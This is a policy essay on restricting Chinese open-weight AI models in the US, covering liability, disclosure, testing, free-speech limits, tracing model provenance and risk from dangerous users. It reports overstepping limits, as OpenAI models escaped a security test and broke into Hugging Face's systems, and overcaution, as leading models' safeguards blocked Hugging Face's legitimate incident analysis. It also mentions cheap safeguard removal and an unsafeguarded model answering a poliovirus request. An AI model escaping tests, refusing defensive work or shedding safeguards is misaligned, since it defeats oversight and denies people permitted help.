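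A liability rule for cloud hosts would probably split them the way TikTok's suppliers split. Amazon and Microsoft rent out many companies' models and would lose little business by dropping the Chinese ones, just as Apple and Google could do without TikTok. Hosts that specialise in open-weight models are closer to Oracle and Akamai, because they would lose much of their business by refusing. They might keep offering the Chinese models, charge more or serve customers from abroad. Tom's Hardware lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50. A host could charge ten times DeepSeek's price to cover its legal risk and still charge less than a fifth of Anthropic's. Fable 5 is the stronger model, but many customers would pay the higher DeepSeek price for routine work.

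A restriction on American repositories would mainly deter casual users of downloaded weights. Others could use a VPN, a file-sharing network or a foreign subsidiary. Britain's piracy blocks changed behaviour only when they covered many sites at once and left a convenient legal service, which here would have to be an equally good permitted model. Copies already on disk would keep working, but their owners would see better models appear every few months. Unlike a drone fleet, which shrinks as its batteries wear out, a downloaded model falls out of use when its owner wants something newer. An effective restriction on new releases could therefore reduce use of downloaded models faster than one might expect, given that the files don't wear out.

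The record abroad is mixed. Huawei's share of the world's network equipment hardly changed, while Kaspersky lost most of its connected organisations worldwide after the American sales ban. Huawei is the better guide for AI models, because Kaspersky's customers needed updates from a company under sanctions and users of an open-weight model do not. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but its GLM models still won customers in 2026, including American ones such as Coinbase.

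Cutting off Huawei's supplies hurt it more than turning away its buyers, but the AI equivalent, controls on advanced chips, does not affect models that are already public. An article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open releases.

China's own government could do more. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, new supply would end on all five routes. Uren (2026) expected them to stop, arguing in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that a government so concerned with control would not long tolerate powerful hacking tools that anyone could download for free.

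### The measures under debate

In July 2026 a White House AI framework left open-weight models alone. Companies can submit closed models for government review before release, but nothing in it restricts open models that are already out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Officials and members of Congress have proposed other measures against Chinese models:

| Measure | Who backs it | Position in early December 2026 | Routes it could affect |
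|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in contractors' work | Senator Tom Cotton; the chairmen of the two House committees | Proposed; the Pentagon already bars DeepSeek from defence work | Government, contractors |
| Entity List additions | An interagency committee in 2025; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called it an option | Not adopted for copying American models, as of October | Mainly the developer's own supplies |
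| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Officials who drafted an executive order in 2025 | Revived as an option in July 2026 | Cloud hosts |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Discussed by the Treasury and the White House science office; welcomed by Representative John Moolenaar | Under discussion | Companies that rent or run the models |
| Official testing with published results | Representative Gabe Evans; the House chairmen | A bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September | All, through buyers' choices |
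| Support for American open-weight models | Cotton, Evans, the House chairmen, much of the industry | The same bill; no funded programme yet | All |

The first three measures resemble ones tried in the earlier cases. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the House chairmen would go further than Cotton by also barring Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That ban would cover power companies and banks with no government contracts, but someone would still have to check what their software contains.

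An Entity List addition mostly punishes the developer. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had listed no company over distillation, although three agencies had accused six Chinese developers of it the month before.

The newer disclosure plan would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

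Airbnb's statements suggest how companies might respond. In October 2025 its chief executive said that its customer service assistant relied heavily on Qwen. In November 2026, after a congressional investigation, the company told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of Chinese models through approved American providers. Airbnb may have been deterred from using Qwen and replaced much of it, or its second statement may have covered all of its AI rather than one assistant. Only a record of which models handled its requests could show which explanation is right.

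Unlike the letters from Congress, a disclosure rule would legally require companies to disclose that they use a Chinese model. But a label reading "uses a Chinese model" would treat very different uses alike. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, also uses Qwen, which it says it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own systems. It would get the same label as a company that sends customers' messages to a server in China. A more useful rule would require companies to disclose which model they started from, who trained it further and where it runs. The House chairmen recommend something similar: a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

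Official testing would help fill a gap in published safety results. SemiAnalysis found such results for only 31 of the 857 Chinese releases, nine of which had them by launch, though developers may have tested privately. Rep. Gabe Evans's (2026) bill would have the Commerce Department assess leading models from adversary countries for data risks, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American open models. With three releases a week, the department could test only the most popular models.

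Test results could work better than Germany's warning against Kaspersky, because they would give managers something specific to weigh, and a developer could fix a flaw that a test exposed and ask for a new test. If managers respond as they did in Germany, many would drop a model with a bad result. A warning will have little effect if customers have already moved to the next version.

Supporting American models has the widest backing because it restricts nobody. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged policymakers to promote open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). OpenAI's signature is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's accusation against the leading closed developers. Most signatories also had a commercial interest. Nvidia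 sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft rents models out. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across industries, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

A competitive American open-weight model would be hard to fund. The House chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. American makers of open models, such as Nvidia with Nemotron and Meta with Muse Glimmer, have other businesses to support them. The drone market shows the risk of protecting domestic makers before they can compete, since Florida's agencies paid far more for far fewer aircraft. The outcome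 could be better for models, because one good release can serve every customer at once. If an American developer published a model as cheap and capable as DeepSeek's, customers who compare prices should start switching to it within weeks. If they did not, price and quality would not be the main reasons they use Chinese models.

### Free speech and emergency powers

The government has the most freedom when it is the buyer, although the San Francisco ruling for Anthropic shows that a court may object if officials use purchasing to punish criticism. A ban on publishing or downloading weights would be much harder to defend in court, because the First Amendment protects speech and publication.

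Whether model weights are speech is unsettled. American appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression since around 2000, because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Hardly anybody can learn an idea by reading a model's billions of weights, and Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions for a machine.

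Another article in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion, predicting that courts will treat laws on large language models as regulation of pure speech and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and choose the least restrictive means. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to the Commerce Department, argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) focuses on chatbot output, which it considers protected speech even when it does harm.

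These positions conflict less than they seem to. Rozenshtein denies a general right to distribute weights, which leaves room for a right in particular cases. A researcher who publishes a small model to prove a scientific point has a stronger claim than a company that uploads a commercial product. People also write with these models, so a ban could burden their speech even if the file is purely functional.

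In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld the law, mainly because China could collect data on 170 million Americans. The same reasoning could support a ban on DeepSeek's own chatbot, but it does not apply to a DeepSeek model running on an American server, where the government would need evidence of hidden flaws.

The president's emergency powers are also limited. The 2019 executive order behind the Kaspersky sales ban is based on a 1977 law that does not let the president block imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. If a court decided that published weights are informational materials, the Commerce Department could not use the order to ban downloads. Congress could still pass a new law, subject to the First Amendment.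 A proposal by Representative Bill Huizenga would use the same 1977 law to sanction companies that copy American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Sanctions that block a company's payments are easier to defend than a ban on free downloads.

Disclosure duties raise a smaller objection, which is that forcing a company to speak can also violate the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may be vulnerable, with California an early test. Courts usually let the government require companies to state plain facts about their own products, and the name of a base model is a plain fact. A requirement to say that the model is dangerous would be much easier to challenge.

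### Telling where a model came from

Every measure that names a developer depends on someone being able to recognise that developer's models. The July letter's signatories conceded that modified versions are hard to trace.

1. Compare the weights. Further training usually changes a model's numbers only a little, so the new file stays close to the old one, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated numbers. This is the strongest evidence, but an investigator needs the file, and companies rarely hand over the models inside their products.
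2. Compare the answers. An investigator sends the same questions to the product and to known models, then looks for shared phrasing and shared mistakes. Any customer can do this. Heavy further training blurs the resemblance, and so does a product that sends different requests to different models.
3. Look for a planted mark. A developer can train a model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. The developer has to cooperate, which a Chinese company has little reason to do for American regulators, and further training may erase the mark.
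4. Keep records. Each company in the chain states what it started from. This works for honest companies and gives prosecutors something to use against dishonest ones.

None of these approaches easily detects distillation. A model that learned from another's answers has separately trained weights, so the first approach finds nothing. The second may find a resemblance without showing how it arose, since many models have learned from the same public text.

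Even a good test would flag many innocent companies if few products contained the restricted model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 products are built on DeepSeek, and a comparison of answers catches 95% of those 500 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 475 products correctly and 475 wrongly. A regulator could use the result to decide which companies to question, but not to prove that a company had signed a false certificate.

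The law also has to say how much of a model's ancestry counts, and no test can settle that. An Atlantic Council article raised the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model on an American company's own servers, one that an American start-up had improved, or a later version hosted in Europe. Cursor's Composer 2 would be a hard case under any rule. A rule that covers every descendant is simple to write but would affect many products. A threshold such as half the computing would give companies a reason to train a little longer until they pass it.

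### When a few remaining users matter most

Governments may also restrict a model, whoever made it, because of what it can do, such as help someone attack a power grid or make a virus. The average fall in use is then a poor measure of success, because the danger comes from a few people who are likely to be the last to give the model up. The average is more useful when the worry is that companies will leak data or depend on a rival country's products, since cutting use by 90% removes roughly 90% of that problem.

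Suppose 100,000 people use an open-weight model and 20 of them are dangerous, each with a 1% chance a year of carrying out a serious attack. A ban persuades 90% of ordinary users to stop but only 10% of the dangerous ones.

| | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 99,980 | 9,998 |
| Dangerous users | 20 | 18 |
| Chance of at least one serious attack in a year | 18.2% | 16.5% |

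Use has fallen by 90%, but the risk has fallen by less than a tenth. The risk could even rise, because some of the people who stop using the models are defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. If losing such tools raised each dangerous user's chance of success from 1% to 1.2%, the yearly risk under the ban would be 19.5%, higher than without the ban.

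Procurement rules are unlikely to deter criminals from using AI models in cyberattacks, and capable models already exist. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer rated Z.ai's newest open-weight model as comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release five months earlier. Removing the Z.ai model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee also points to break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

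Evidence about biological weapons is thinner. Tech Policy Press reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but not that the instructions would work in a laboratory.

An American open-weight model would be just as useful to an attacker as a foreign one with the same skills and equally removable safeguards, so support for American open models can undercut an effort to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. The July letter's signatories reply that defenders need tools as strong as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, which probably varies by danger. A software company can repair a flaw within days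 of finding it, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer.

Delaying access to a model looks more promising than banning it after release. If the 20 dangerous users in the example got the model six months later, the chance of a serious attack in the first year would fall from 18.2% to about 10%. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview limited access for roughly five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. According to Uren, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The developer of a hosted model can therefore usually give defenders about that much time to prepare.

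The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a government can act on every user. Tech Policy Press argued that official safety reviews should cover open-weight models, and rejected the objection that testing is pointless when users can remove the safeguards. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves before measuring what the model can do. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the need for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the rules on AI. But a British or American review cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing.

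Controls on computing power may still catch some dangerous users after a model is published. Running the largest models requires rented servers or expensive hardware, and cloud companies that check their customers' identities could refuse some customers or report suspicious work. These checks would mostly stop people without money or patience, and they will become less useful as developers fit the same skills into smaller models that run on an ordinary computer.
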